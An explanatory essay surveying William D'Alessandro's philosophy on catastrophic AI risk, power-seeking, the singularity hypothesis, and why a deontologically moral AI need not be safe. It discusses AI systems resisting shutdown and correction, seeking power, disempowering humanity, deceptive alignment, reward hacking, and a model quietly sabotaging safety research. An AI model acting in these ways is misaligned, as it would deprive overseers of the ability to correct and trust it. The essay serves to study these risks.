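# William D'Alessandro on arguments for catastrophic AI risk and deontological safety

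## Who D'Alessandro is and what his survey says about catastrophic AI risk

William D'Alessandro is a philosopher of science, mathematics and artificial intelligence (AI) at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. He has a doctorate in philosophy and a master's degree in mathematics from the University of Illinois Chicago. After a postdoctoral fellowship in Munich, he was a Philosophy Fellow at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, from January to August 2023. He then held a research fellowship at Oxford before moving to William & Mary. His main subject is explanation, mostly in mathematics. According to his faculty page, he also studies how increasingly powerful AI systems affect people's lives and institutions.

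Much of that second strand is about alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people want. A system is misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with its designers' intentions. Misalignment can be trivial, but some philosophers and computer scientists fear that in a very capable system it could cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of globally devastating harm, or of a threat to human existence, autonomy or potential. A self-driving car killing a pedestrian is a tragedy, but the harm is far too limited to count as catastrophic in this sense.

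One idea for alignment is to give an AI a moral theory to follow, and two families of theory are often discussed. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best results. Deontologists hold that morality requires or forbids some acts for reasons other than how good their results are overall, so it may be wrong to kill one person even to save five. D'Alessandro has argued that an AI guided by standard deontology would not necessarily be safe. He also wrote a survey of arguments for catastrophic AI risk with Adam Bales of Oxford and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini of Rutgers University–Newark.

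In the survey *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review two arguments, the Problem of Power-Seeking and the Singularity Hypothesis. They ask readers to judge the arguments by their plausibility and not to expect proof. A companion survey from 2025 covers approaches to making AI safe. Opinions in the field vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks human extinction is the default outcome of advanced AI. Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, and David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt, doubts that the risk is even that large.

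The survey sets aside harm that people deliberately cause with AI. D'Alessandro, Lloyd and Sharadin discussed biological and chemical misuse in a short 2023 comment, "Large Language Models and Biorisk". Later evidence is somewhat reassuring. For "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. They found that AI help made no significant difference to completing a core set of tasks, but the trial did not cover experts or the stronger models of 2026.

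### The Problem of Power-Seeking

Power-seeking means acquiring resources, resisting shutdown and resisting correction as means to some further goal. Bales and colleagues build the case from four questions.

An AI might seek power because power would help it achieve its other goals. A system whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers to search the space of possible proofs. It would also need to stay switched on to keep proving theorems. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom generalised the point into the Instrumental Convergence Thesis, which holds that certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. If the thesis is right, an AI could seek power even if nobody designed it to.

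An AI system far cleverer than any human might gain power by running sophisticated misinformation campaigns, inventing weapons or making a fortune on the stock market. Bales and colleagues prefer the word "supercapability" to "superintelligence" because the argument doesn't depend on consciousness or on a single thing called general intelligence. The system only has to be very good at the tasks that bring power. Since software is easy to copy, a huge population of capable systems could also gain power by cooperating, even if none of them were brilliant. People may also hand power over voluntarily, as an army does when it lets software control its drones.

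Catastrophe could follow because humans and machines would compete for resources and influence. An AI might disempower people to stop them from interfering, or seize things that they need to live. Bales later examined this step more closely in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), which distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the ability to make others do things. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect AI systems to seek power-to, but one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients get well. Human loss of control over civilisation becomes more plausible if AI systems have long-term, large-scale goals, and the argument for human disempowerment is most straightforward if force serves those goals better than trade. Bales leaves open whether either condition will hold.

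Finally, people might deploy such a system for several reasons. Some would not take the danger seriously, just as some are unconcerned about climate change. Companies and governments compete, and a race leaves less attention for safety. A system could also be deceptively aligned, meaning that it appears safe during development but becomes dangerous once deployed, so its makers would learn of the problem too late.

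Steven Pinker has replied that people build these machines and can build them to be safe, especially since catastrophe is bad for business. Bales and colleagues accept this in principle, but good intentions help only if developers can foresee the misbehaviour, and current methods of building AI make that hard. In reinforcement learning, a central technique, the system attempts its task without instructions from the designer on how to do it. It receives a reward signal for each attempt, and the training process modifies it to earn more reward in future.

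This can go wrong even when everyone is careful. One system for a boat-racing video game was rewarded for in-game points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for winning. It learned to steer the boat in circles, collecting points repeatedly, and did not win the race. This is reward misspecification, in which the reward encourages behaviour the designers did not want. Goal misgeneralization can occur even with a well-chosen reward. In 2022, Shah and colleagues trained a system to gather virtual apples while avoiding attacks by monsters. It learned to collect shields, which helped. When the researchers put it in a world with no monsters, it kept collecting shields, although this habit had been useful only in training and now wasted effort.

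Both examples come from simple games. They show that the mechanisms are real, but they provide little evidence of how badly a far more capable system would go wrong. Much of the later dispute is about that question.

### Which goals, and whether any

Critics have disputed both individual parts of the Instrumental Convergence Thesis and the thesis as a whole. Peter Salib argues that self-improvement is not a convergent subgoal, because an AI might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor and so might see improvement as a risk. Dmitri Gallow examined the proposed subgoals one by one and found that some are plausibly convergent and others are not. Ben Goertzel suspects that the thesis seems obvious only because we picture machines as people.

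Another objection is that a machine intelligent enough to threaten us would also be intelligent enough to see that it shouldn't. The standard answer is the Orthogonality Thesis, the claim that arbitrarily high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom defends it by defining intelligence as skill at finding means to ends, so a superb planner could have a pointless or monstrous goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept this for intelligence in Bostrom's sense, but argue that a machine would threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals and change them. They argue that such a machine would seek rational and ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that history is full of people who had general intelligence and threatened large parts of humanity without ever examining their goals in this way. This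 reply puts the burden of proof back on Müller and Cannon, though it doesn't show what machines would do.

The most useful passage in the survey starts from Goertzel's remark that future systems will not have random goals, because human intentions, training data and technical limits will all constrain them. A claim about most possible goals could therefore be true but irrelevant. It matters whether power would help future systems achieve the goals they actually have, and whether those goals are compatible with high intelligence. This is a problem for the sceptics too, because Gallow's negative results assume an AI whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and nobody is likely to build one. Bales and colleagues want both camps to say more about the goals that future systems are likely to pursue, and anyone who doubts that those goals will be constrained should explain why.

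Advanced AI may not even have goals. Carlsmith argues that it will, because systems that pursue goals are good at complicated real-world tasks, so designers may build in goal pursuit deliberately, or it may emerge unintentionally in training. Eric Drexler thinks people can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense.

Others have tried to show from rationality alone that an AI will have goals. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it began, with less money. Coherence arguments generalise from such cases to the claim that an AI nobody can exploit must behave as though it maximises expected utility, which means scoring every outcome and picking the act with the best probability-weighted score. Elliott Thornley and Bales have both objected that avoiding exploitation is less closely tied to maximising expected utility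 than these arguments claim.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes finding power useful from pursuing it. He observes that Bales and colleagues, like many other writers, define instrumental convergence as a claim about what would be useful for an agent's goals. The argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

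Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues offered the leading theorem in 2021. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where V* is the most value the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, γ is the weight the agent gives to the future (from 0 up to but not including 1), and E is an average over the rewards the agent might turn out to have. In plain words, power is the ability to do well later, whatever one turns out to want. The proof then works by counting. Suppose a patient agent can switch itself off for good, or stay on and settle in any one of three other states. Shuffle four different rewards among the four states. In three quarters of the shuffles the best state is one that the agent can reach only by staying on, and in that sense "most" reward functions favour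 avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad has three complaints. First, avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking over. It explains why an AI already bent on disempowering people would be hard to stop, but not why it would be bent on that. Second, the same counting can favour a harmless outcome. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a closed network of many harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. With thirty such states and three outside, about ten in eleven shuffles of the agent's values favour Dreamland. Either the threat has an absurdly easy fix, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, in which case the number of states was never much evidence about shutdown either. Third, an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them, and training does not assign values at random. This is a sharper form of the survey's own point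 about actual goals, and it seems to me decisive against reading the theorem, by itself, as a forecast.

Thorstad argues less convincingly that language models understand people too well to go badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right moral reasons. But an answer to a question about a plan is weak evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a long task, and a deceptively aligned system would give the same answer.

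### The Singularity Hypothesis

The second argument is based on the Singularity Hypothesis, which predicts a period of rapid, self-reinforcing improvement once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Such an "intelligence explosion" could produce the supercapable systems that make power-seeking frightening. It could also result from power-seeking, if an AI improved itself to better achieve its goals.

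David Chalmers gave the argument its best-known form in 2010. His first premise is that there will be human-level AI before long. The second is that if there is, AI+, meaning AI that surpasses most humans, will follow soon after. The third is that if there is AI+, then AI++, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, will follow soon after. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, shortages and decisions to stop. He supports the first premise by arguing that if evolution, a blind process, could produce human intelligence, nothing in principle prevents engineers from doing it. The second holds if people can extend the method that produced AI, or if AI helps to find a method they can extend. The third rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent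 systems.

Bostrom's version has a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving AI, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the next improvement. After a point Bostrom calls crossover, most of the effort comes from AI itself, so optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt = kI and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth can be faster. For instance, if dI/dt = kI², intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time.

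Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks that these growth assumptions lack support. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad argues that such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to doubt them. Good ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept improving chips only by adding large amounts of labour and money. Bottlenecks also limit growth. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Energy, capital and the size of atoms set physical limits. And exponential growth in computing power has brought, at best, linear gains in performance at chess, Go,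 protein folding and weather prediction.

He also finds Chalmers's evidence weak. Chalmers argues that Alan Turing's modest advantage over an average person let him design a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing important. D'Alessandro objects that this is a single example from the very start of the field, when easy discoveries remained, and that Chalmers conflates Turing's intelligence with his talent for design.

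The chess figures are hard to interpret, though. Each equal gain in Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor, so progress that is linear in rating is exponential in odds. It is unclear which of the two measures growth in intelligence.

Bales and colleagues press this question against the proportionality thesis itself. Let I(t) be the amount of intelligence at our disposal at time t, and C(t) our capacity to design intelligent systems. If C is proportional to I, then one fixed positive number, a, links the two at every moment:

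C(t) = a × I(t)

The equation makes sense only if amounts of intelligence can be multiplied. Suppose we can only rank three systems from worst to best. We could label them 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 100. Both sets of labels fit the ranking, but the first makes the best system one and a half times as intelligent as the middle one, and the second makes it fifty times as intelligent. The ranking gives no reason to prefer either set, so "a times as intelligent" has no meaning and we can't state the proportionality thesis.

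Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the related complaint that current measurements of AI capability lack a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat. Even such a scale would not be enough for the formula, because multiplication also requires a true zero. Celsius lacks one, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

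One response is to drop intelligence from the argument. Chalmers showed that the argument works with any capability that contributes to its own growth, and some quantities, such as hours of research work, have natural units. The thesis would then be meaningful but might still be false, because returns could diminish. Bales and colleagues sympathise with Thorstad's call for more evidence, but they find the thesis less outlandish than it looks. A 10% gain in intelligence might improve design only indirectly, by giving human engineers ideas, and only after years of trial and error. Proportionality also has to hold only for enough steps to reach AI++. This relaxed version is easier to believe, but a series of slow, uncertain steps does not look much like an explosion.

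They conclude that it remains unsettled whether AI will seek power and whether it will improve itself explosively. Two of the three have shown elsewhere which way they lean. Bales, in his paper on disempowerment, guesses that AI will not insatiably seek power, partly because he doubts steps in the power-seeking argument and partly because he expects people to act against the risk. Kirk-Giannini is more worried. In an abstract for MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*, he weighed the philosophical challenges to that argument and concluded that there was "still cause for serious concern".

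Kirk-Giannini has also defended the singularity hypothesis. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. In an online exchange about the paper, Kirk-Giannini and a critic debated whether a thousand copies of one AI researcher would do the work of a thousand researchers. Kirk-Giannini thought the effort would grow roughly in line with the number of copies. The critic replied that the copies would all share the same blind spots.

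AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, so part of this can be measured. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report from the evaluator METR, found that the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take, doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours for public models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from November, reported that its agents had an unaided success rate of 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models. Anthropic, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Models'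 judgment lags behind. METR staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These figures are strong evidence that AI contributes to AI research, which is the starting point of the Singularity Hypothesis, but they do not establish that each gain produces a proportionate further gain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes the same distinction. A roughly twofold speed-up of AI progress at Anthropic, which METR had assessed earlier that month, moved him strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the feedback loop.

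## Why he holds that a moral AI is not the same as a safe AI

D'Alessandro holds that a moral AI is not necessarily a safe one. Something like human morality does look necessary for safety, since a powerful AI might not care about the right things, and keeping AI weak forever is unrealistic when competition favours more capable systems. Morality can also seem sufficient, because people with firm principles are generally trustworthy and nobody expects a decent person to wipe out a city.

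D'Alessandro's *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (published online in 2024 and in a journal issue in 2025) explains why deontology looks like the best moral theory for making AI safe, before arguing against the idea. Deontology is perhaps the most popular theory among specialists in ethics, going by a 2020 survey, although virtue ethics, which centres on good character, did best among philosophers in general. Logicians have developed formal systems for reasoning about duties and permissions, and language models have shown promise at sorting acts into the categories that deontologists use. Many deontological theories also include strong rules against harming people. The rival theories look worse for safety, since standard consequentialism recommends a dangerous act whenever that act has the best expected results, and virtue ethics has no widely accepted formulation that makes clear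 predictions about safety.

Deontology's popularity and good logic would make it easier to install and to defend in public, but only its rules against harm give any reason to expect safety. D'Alessandro thinks those rules can backfire, partly because some of them support the view that creating new people is wrong. But he first argues more generally that morality and safety are different properties, and that safety should take priority when the two conflict badly enough.

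### Two properties that can come apart

For D'Alessandro, an AI is morally aligned only if it has a set of rules or heuristics, M, that meets three conditions. The first, Applicability, is that M can determine how choiceworthy any possible act is in any situation, and that the AI can work this out in practice, at least roughly. An AI that can judge only two of its four options, one good and one bad, might pick the good one and miss a much better one among the other two. M would also be useless if applying it took a galaxy's worth of computers and a billion years.

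The second condition, Guidance, is that M largely guides what the AI does. The AI need not always take the morally best option, but one that gave a weight of 0.2 to moral permissibility and 0.8 to saving resources would not qualify. The third, Morality, is that M has a good claim to be called moral. An AI that judged every act by how many paperclips it produced could satisfy Applicability and Guidance, but not Morality. An AI could satisfy Morality by following a plausible moral theory, by learning to imitate ordinary moral judgments, or by devising its own principles through a suitable learning process. D'Alessandro assumes that engineers can install whichever principles they choose. This assumption favors his opponents, because moral alignment could not make AI safe if engineers were unable to do this.

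D'Alessandro calls an AI safe if its behaviour does not unduly harm or endanger humans, and above all if it is unlikely to cause extinction or a similar catastrophe. The definition needs the word "unduly" because almost every act has some chance of eventually hurting someone, so an AI that could never risk harm could do hardly anything. Even a safe AI might also face only harmful options and carefully pick the mildest. D'Alessandro does not try to say how much harm is undue. He considers only harms so extreme that anyone would call an AI unsafe if it had a real chance of causing them.

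An AI can be moral or safe without being both. A rude, dishonest chatbot is safe but not moral if it can talk only to a few researchers who know not to be bothered by its insults. A consequentialist AI that could produce the best expected results by sacrificing many human test subjects is dangerous even though it strictly follows a serious moral theory.

Being moral, in this sense, requires only following plausible moral rules, which can be wrong. Engineers can only aim at rules that seem right to them, because there is no agreed way to check that a moral theory is correct. Someone who says that a moral AI would be safe presumably means an AI with the right morality, so this definition may look like a trick, but it describes what engineers could actually set out to build.

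D'Alessandro also considers a sceptic who refuses to separate being moral from being safe. The sceptic argues that a morally aligned AI's acts are morally justifiable, so any harm they cause is appropriate all things considered, however shocking it looks. Since it makes no sense to complain about such acts, the sceptic concludes that it makes no sense to call a moral AI unsafe.

The most obvious reply is that the AI may be faithfully following a popular but false moral theory, in which case its acts may not be justified. D'Alessandro also doubts that moral justification settles what anyone should do. He cites the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who argues that morality is one standard among several. In one of Dorsey's examples, Andrea can go to a distant private college, which matters greatly to her plans, or stay at the local state university and support her struggling family. Dorsey thinks morality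 requires her to stay, but that it would be appropriate, all things considered, for her to go. Many readers will say instead that morality permits Andrea to leave, in which case the example shows no conflict between morality and what she should do.

D'Alessandro's best reply grants, for the sake of argument, that morality always has the last word. To defend a particular AI's action as moral, we would still have to be confident of four things: that the rules we tried to give the AI are objectively correct, that our method reliably gave it those rules, that it can apply them correctly to concrete cases, and that it can approximate the right answer where it cannot apply them directly. If we were 90% sure of each, and the four were independent, we would be only about 66% sure of them all (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). So if an AI concludes that humanity should end, it is at least as reasonable to doubt the AI's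 morals as to doubt our own.

### Why safety should come first

Suppose engineers must choose between an AI that is moral but possibly unsafe and one that is safe but possibly immoral. D'Alessandro gives four reasons for choosing the safe one.

People can usually undo a safety measure, but they could not undo extinction or stop an AI that had gained a decisive advantage and used it to lock in a long dystopia. Anyone who is even slightly unsure that an AI is acting on the correct principles should therefore favour safety until they have removed as much of the doubt as possible. Caution can also do permanent harm, since people will die if a restrained AI takes ten years longer to cure a disease. But humanity could recover from a delay, and not from the harms that D'Alessandro has in mind.

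He then argues that people could have compelling non-moral reasons to survive, even if it were morally right for an AI to end humanity. Extinction would ruin our long-term plans, cut short what one philosopher regards as an incomparably great story, and might destroy a kind of diversity that is valuable in itself. D'Alessandro borrows a case from Bostrom in which maximising pleasure is the true morality and an AI could turn all human matter into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom would still set aside a small corner of the universe for human flourishing. The case supports D'Alessandro's argument less than it seems to, because Bostrom's reserve gives up only a sliver of the total value. Someone could accept that compromise and still doubt that a good story outweighs a moral reason strong enough to justify ending humanity.

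The next reason concerns moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If realism is false, there is no true morality to give an AI, and moral rules may have only the force of strong social conventions. D'Alessandro thinks they would then be too weak to outweigh our other reasons for wanting safety. He finds it reasonable to allow some chance that realism is false, but it seems certain to him that we have self-interested reasons to protect humanity's future. However, many doubts about objective moral reasons apply equally to objective reasons of self-interest. If neither kind exists, most people still very much want humanity to survive. That desire may be all the argument needs, though many people also very much want to do what is right.

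The last reason is a moral one. In "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined kind, fair and far-sighted aliens who know our history well and realise that this part of the universe will never improve while humans are in it. Williams thought that we would be right to resist them rather than help them get rid of us, and that something like loyalty to humanity explains why. If so, people would have no straightforward duty to submit to extinction by an AI, however good and wise they took it to be. Loyalty to one's own group has a poor record as a moral principle, and a critic will ask why loyalty to a species is any better than loyalty to a race. D'Alessandro claims only that a view like Williams's deserves some credence.

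The appeals to loyalty and to non-moral reasons would apply even to an AI known to be perfectly moral, but both are contentious. The argument from irreversible harm is much harder to reject. It is also strongest when engineers are unsure whether they have the right rules and whether they have installed them properly, as they are likely to be. D'Alessandro accepts that the case for safety could weaken once people know much more and have thought much more carefully.

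D'Alessandro argues that many plausible moral rules would not make an AI safe, including some natural and appealing ones, though he expects that others would. He doesn't think moral alignment is pointless or harmful, and he suggests that a well-understood moral theory could help engineers make chatbots less deceptive. He also doesn't think safety should always take priority over morality, only when the risk of catastrophe is great enough. An AI that killed five people to perfect a technology that would dramatically improve human life would be unsafe by many reasonable standards, but it does not immediately follow that nobody should build it.

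D'Alessandro does not claim that deontologists in general approve of extinction, although a few do. He suspects that the average person who found that a favourite theory condoned it would take this as strong evidence against the theory. Common sense, uncertainty, social pressure and a dislike of risk all hold people back from acting on such a theory, and we can't rely on an AI to hold back in the same way. How worrying this is should depend on how the AI got its morals. His definition of a moral AI includes one that learned to imitate ordinary moral judgments. Such an AI might well pick up ordinary hesitation too, but one that reasons strictly from an explicit theory has less to stop it.

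### Why a list of forbidden acts is not an easy fix

There seems to be a simple way to make an AI both moral and safe by definition. An AI with any moral rules M could also be given a set of safety rules S, such as "never kill people" or an order to obey certain humans. It would do whatever M recommends unless that broke a rule in S, in which case it would take the option that M ranks highest among those S allows.

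D'Alessandro explains that risk makes moral rules hard for an AI to apply. "Never kill people" is clear enough when the AI knows exactly what an act will do, but usually it will know only the odds. If its rules forbid every act with any chance of causing serious harm, they forbid practically everything, and the AI cannot act.

Suppose instead that S permits an act only if the probability p that it is safe exceeds a threshold t, say 99%. The AI can now act, but it has no guidance when every option falls below the threshold. An act certain to kill a thousand people and an act certain to cause human extinction both have p = 0, so S forbids both and gives no reason to prefer either. If the AI has to choose, it is crucial that it choose the thousand deaths. Falling back on M helps little, because the point of adding S was to guard against M's mistakes.

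Any threshold is also arbitrary, and critics can always call it too high or too low. Small risks add up. If an AI performs a thousand independent acts that are each 99.9% safe, every act passes a 99% threshold, but the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 63%.

An obvious repair is to rank forbidden acts by how bad and how likely the harm would be. That requires a theory of how duties, probabilities and benefits fit together. D'Alessandro quotes the philosopher Barrington's list of requirements for such a theory. A correct theory would forbid acts that are likely enough to violate a duty, whatever the benefits, but it would let benefits justify small enough risks. It would also require agents to keep violations as mild as possible, take small probabilities into account, and put higher-ranking duties before lower-ranking considerations. Each requirement is reasonable by itself, but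 philosophers have found it hard to construct such a theory, and none has yet won wide acceptance or escaped problem cases.

Engineers can still use a safety rule that philosophers find unsatisfactory. A crude threshold combined with a crude ranking of disasters, for example, might prevent a lot of harm. D'Alessandro concludes only that there is no easy and uncontroversial way to make an arbitrary moral theory safe by adding bans.

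AI companies already combine bans with judgment. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions run out, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm means both respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for an act's foreseeable consequences. OpenAI sets the boundaries, and developers and users direct the model within them.

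This looks much like adding S to M, except that the foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, whereas D'Alessandro's M is a morality. OpenAI's revised Model Spec also includes a principle of cooperating when humans monitor, correct or shut down a model, according to the Japanese report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That is close in spirit to putting safety first, because people can still fix a mistake in the values of an AI that accepts correction.

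Considering consequences gives a model some basis for choosing when every option is risky, but the model still has to weigh the consequences. Worked examples could help, but the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the spec. The report compares OpenAI's approach with that of Anthropic, whose models are also meant to follow written principles, called a constitution.

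A model's values could also interfere with safety in less dramatic ways. For example, a model with ethical doubts about a piece of safety research might quietly do it badly. That would fit D'Alessandro's claim that moral scruples and safety can conflict, but it would be little evidence for his larger worry, since poor research is far less serious than a catastrophe.

### Losing control without being harmed

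An AI could also take control of humanity's future without injuring anyone. It might keep people healthy and comfortable while making every important decision itself. It is unclear whether such an AI would be safe in D'Alessandro's sense, because that depends on what counts as undue harm.

In "Artificial Power, Domination and Control of Humanity's Future", forthcoming in *Philosophical Quarterly*, D'Alessandro asks what would be wrong with losing control to AI systems. According to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their work, some writers rank this outcome with extinction as a worst-case catastrophe. One natural explanation is that AI systems might come to dominate us, and D'Alessandro examines whether that explanation is right.

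The idea of domination comes from republican political philosophy, which defines freedom as independence from the arbitrary power of others. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae gives the usual starting point, which is that A dominates B when A has arbitrary or unconstrained power to interfere with B. A does not have to use the power. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that in Roman thought a slave was unfree no matter how much latitude the master allowed.

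By the same reasoning, people would be unfree under a kind and scrupulous AI that could do whatever it liked to them. Better morals would change how the AI treated them, but would not take away its power over them. In Bales's terms, the problem would be the AI's power-over, even if it never misused it. This would explain why someone might fear losing control even to an AI with excellent values.

The explanation depends on disputed claims, though. MacRae notes that it is hard to say what sorts of entities can dominate or be dominated, so one cannot assume that an AI qualifies. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has also challenged how much weight republicans give non-domination in deciding what the law and the state should do, as Pettit acknowledges. If freedom from domination matters less than republicans think, the fear of losing control needs some other basis, such as the possibility that the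 AI will not stay kind.

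## Whether an AI that follows deontological rules would be safe

Even if an AI can be moral without being safe, some moral theory might still make it both. Deontology looks like the best candidate, so D'Alessandro examines three kinds of it. He picks kinds with many expert defenders, because developers who wanted a deontological AI would probably start with a popular, well-developed theory. He thinks two of them can lead to the conclusion that people should stop having children, and that the third gives an AI no good reason to treat human extinction as especially bad.

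### The case against having children

Strict deontologists think that some acts are always wrong, so killing one innocent person is wrong even if it would save a million. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Moderate deontologists rely instead on the harm-benefit asymmetry, the principle that reasons against causing a harm are much, but not infinitely, stronger than reasons for providing an equal benefit. On this view, killing one person to save another is wrong, but killing one to save a million may be acceptable. Many deontologists also accept the procreation asymmetry, which says that we have strong reasons not to create people with bad lives but only weak reasons, or none, to create people with good lives.

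Anti-natalism is the view that creating new people is morally wrong. Its best-known defender, the philosopher David Benatar, argues that most human lives are very bad. D'Alessandro points out that a moderate deontologist can become an anti-natalist without being so gloomy:

1. Procreation causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a kind of harming, and causing pleasure is a kind of benefiting.
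3. By the harm-benefit asymmetry, a harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The benefits that the new person can expect are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So procreation is wrong.

Whether a moderate deontologist ends up an anti-natalist depends on how much extra weight they give to harm. Suppose a life contains 10 units of benefit and 4 units of harm. If harm counts double, the benefit is greater, 10 to 8, and the parents may have the child. If harm counts five times as much, the harm is greater, 20 to 10, and they may not. The verdict changes at a weight of 2.5. Nobody knows how to measure lives in such units or which weight is correct, so the argument shows only that a moderate deontologist could end up an anti-natalist.

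*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that deontologists have thought carefully about procreation for generations and most accept it, so the correct asymmetry is probably too weak to forbid it. Perhaps the good in a typical life vastly outweighs the bad, or perhaps people are the best judges of their own lives, and many are glad to exist.

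This is also a problem for D'Alessandro. He chose these theories because experts endorse them, but an AI that learned deontology as the experts hold it would presumably learn that having children is fine. His worry must be about an AI that adopts the experts' general principle but not their judgments about particular cases.

### The paralysis argument

A related argument implies that nearly everything is forbidden. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, begin with a drive to the supermarket. The trip slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child later that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. That child and its descendants will help some people and hurt others. Over the centuries the drive may cause many deaths and prevent many others, and the driver has no idea which number will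 be larger.

They compare this to rolling a pair of magic dice. A low total saves a life, a high total kills someone, and you get a dollar for rolling. Deontologists would normally say you shouldn't roll, because the chance of saving someone doesn't make up for the chance of killing someone. But whenever we leave the house, we also take a chance of saving someone and a chance of killing someone for the sake of some benefit.

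People will also suffer if the driver stays at home, so the argument depends on the distinction between doing and allowing harm as well. Many deontologists accept this distinction, on which reasons against causing a harm are stronger than reasons against letting it happen. It explains why a surgeon may not take one person's organs to save three others, though a rescuer may let one person drown to save three.

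Suppose that harm we cause has a weight of 3, harm we allow has a weight of 1, and benefits have a weight of 1 whether we cause or allow them. Suppose also that driving and staying at home each lead to 100 units of unforeseeable harm and 100 of benefit. Driving then scores 100 − 300 = −200, and staying at home scores 100 − 100 = 0. The benefit of buying a carton of milk is too small to make up the difference, so the driver should stay at home, and by the same reasoning should do as little as possible.

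MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd. In the abstract of the published version of *The Paralysis Argument*, they recommend that deontologists avoid it by accepting a very demanding duty to do good, with a focus on the long-term future. According to the forum post, this solution fails by the argument's own standards, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes astronomical amounts of future suffering more likely, and that suffering counts heavily under a strong asymmetry.

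Unruh gives a different reply in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), arguing that the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it when an act does not raise anyone's risk of harm in advance. Driving to the shop makes no particular future person more likely to get hurt, so the weight on doing harm drops from 3 to 1, and both options score 0.

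D'Alessandro says in a footnote that he believes this is the correct response. So he doesn't think deontology, properly understood, leads to paralysis, and the paralysis argument can support his case only as a warning about an AI that misunderstands deontology.

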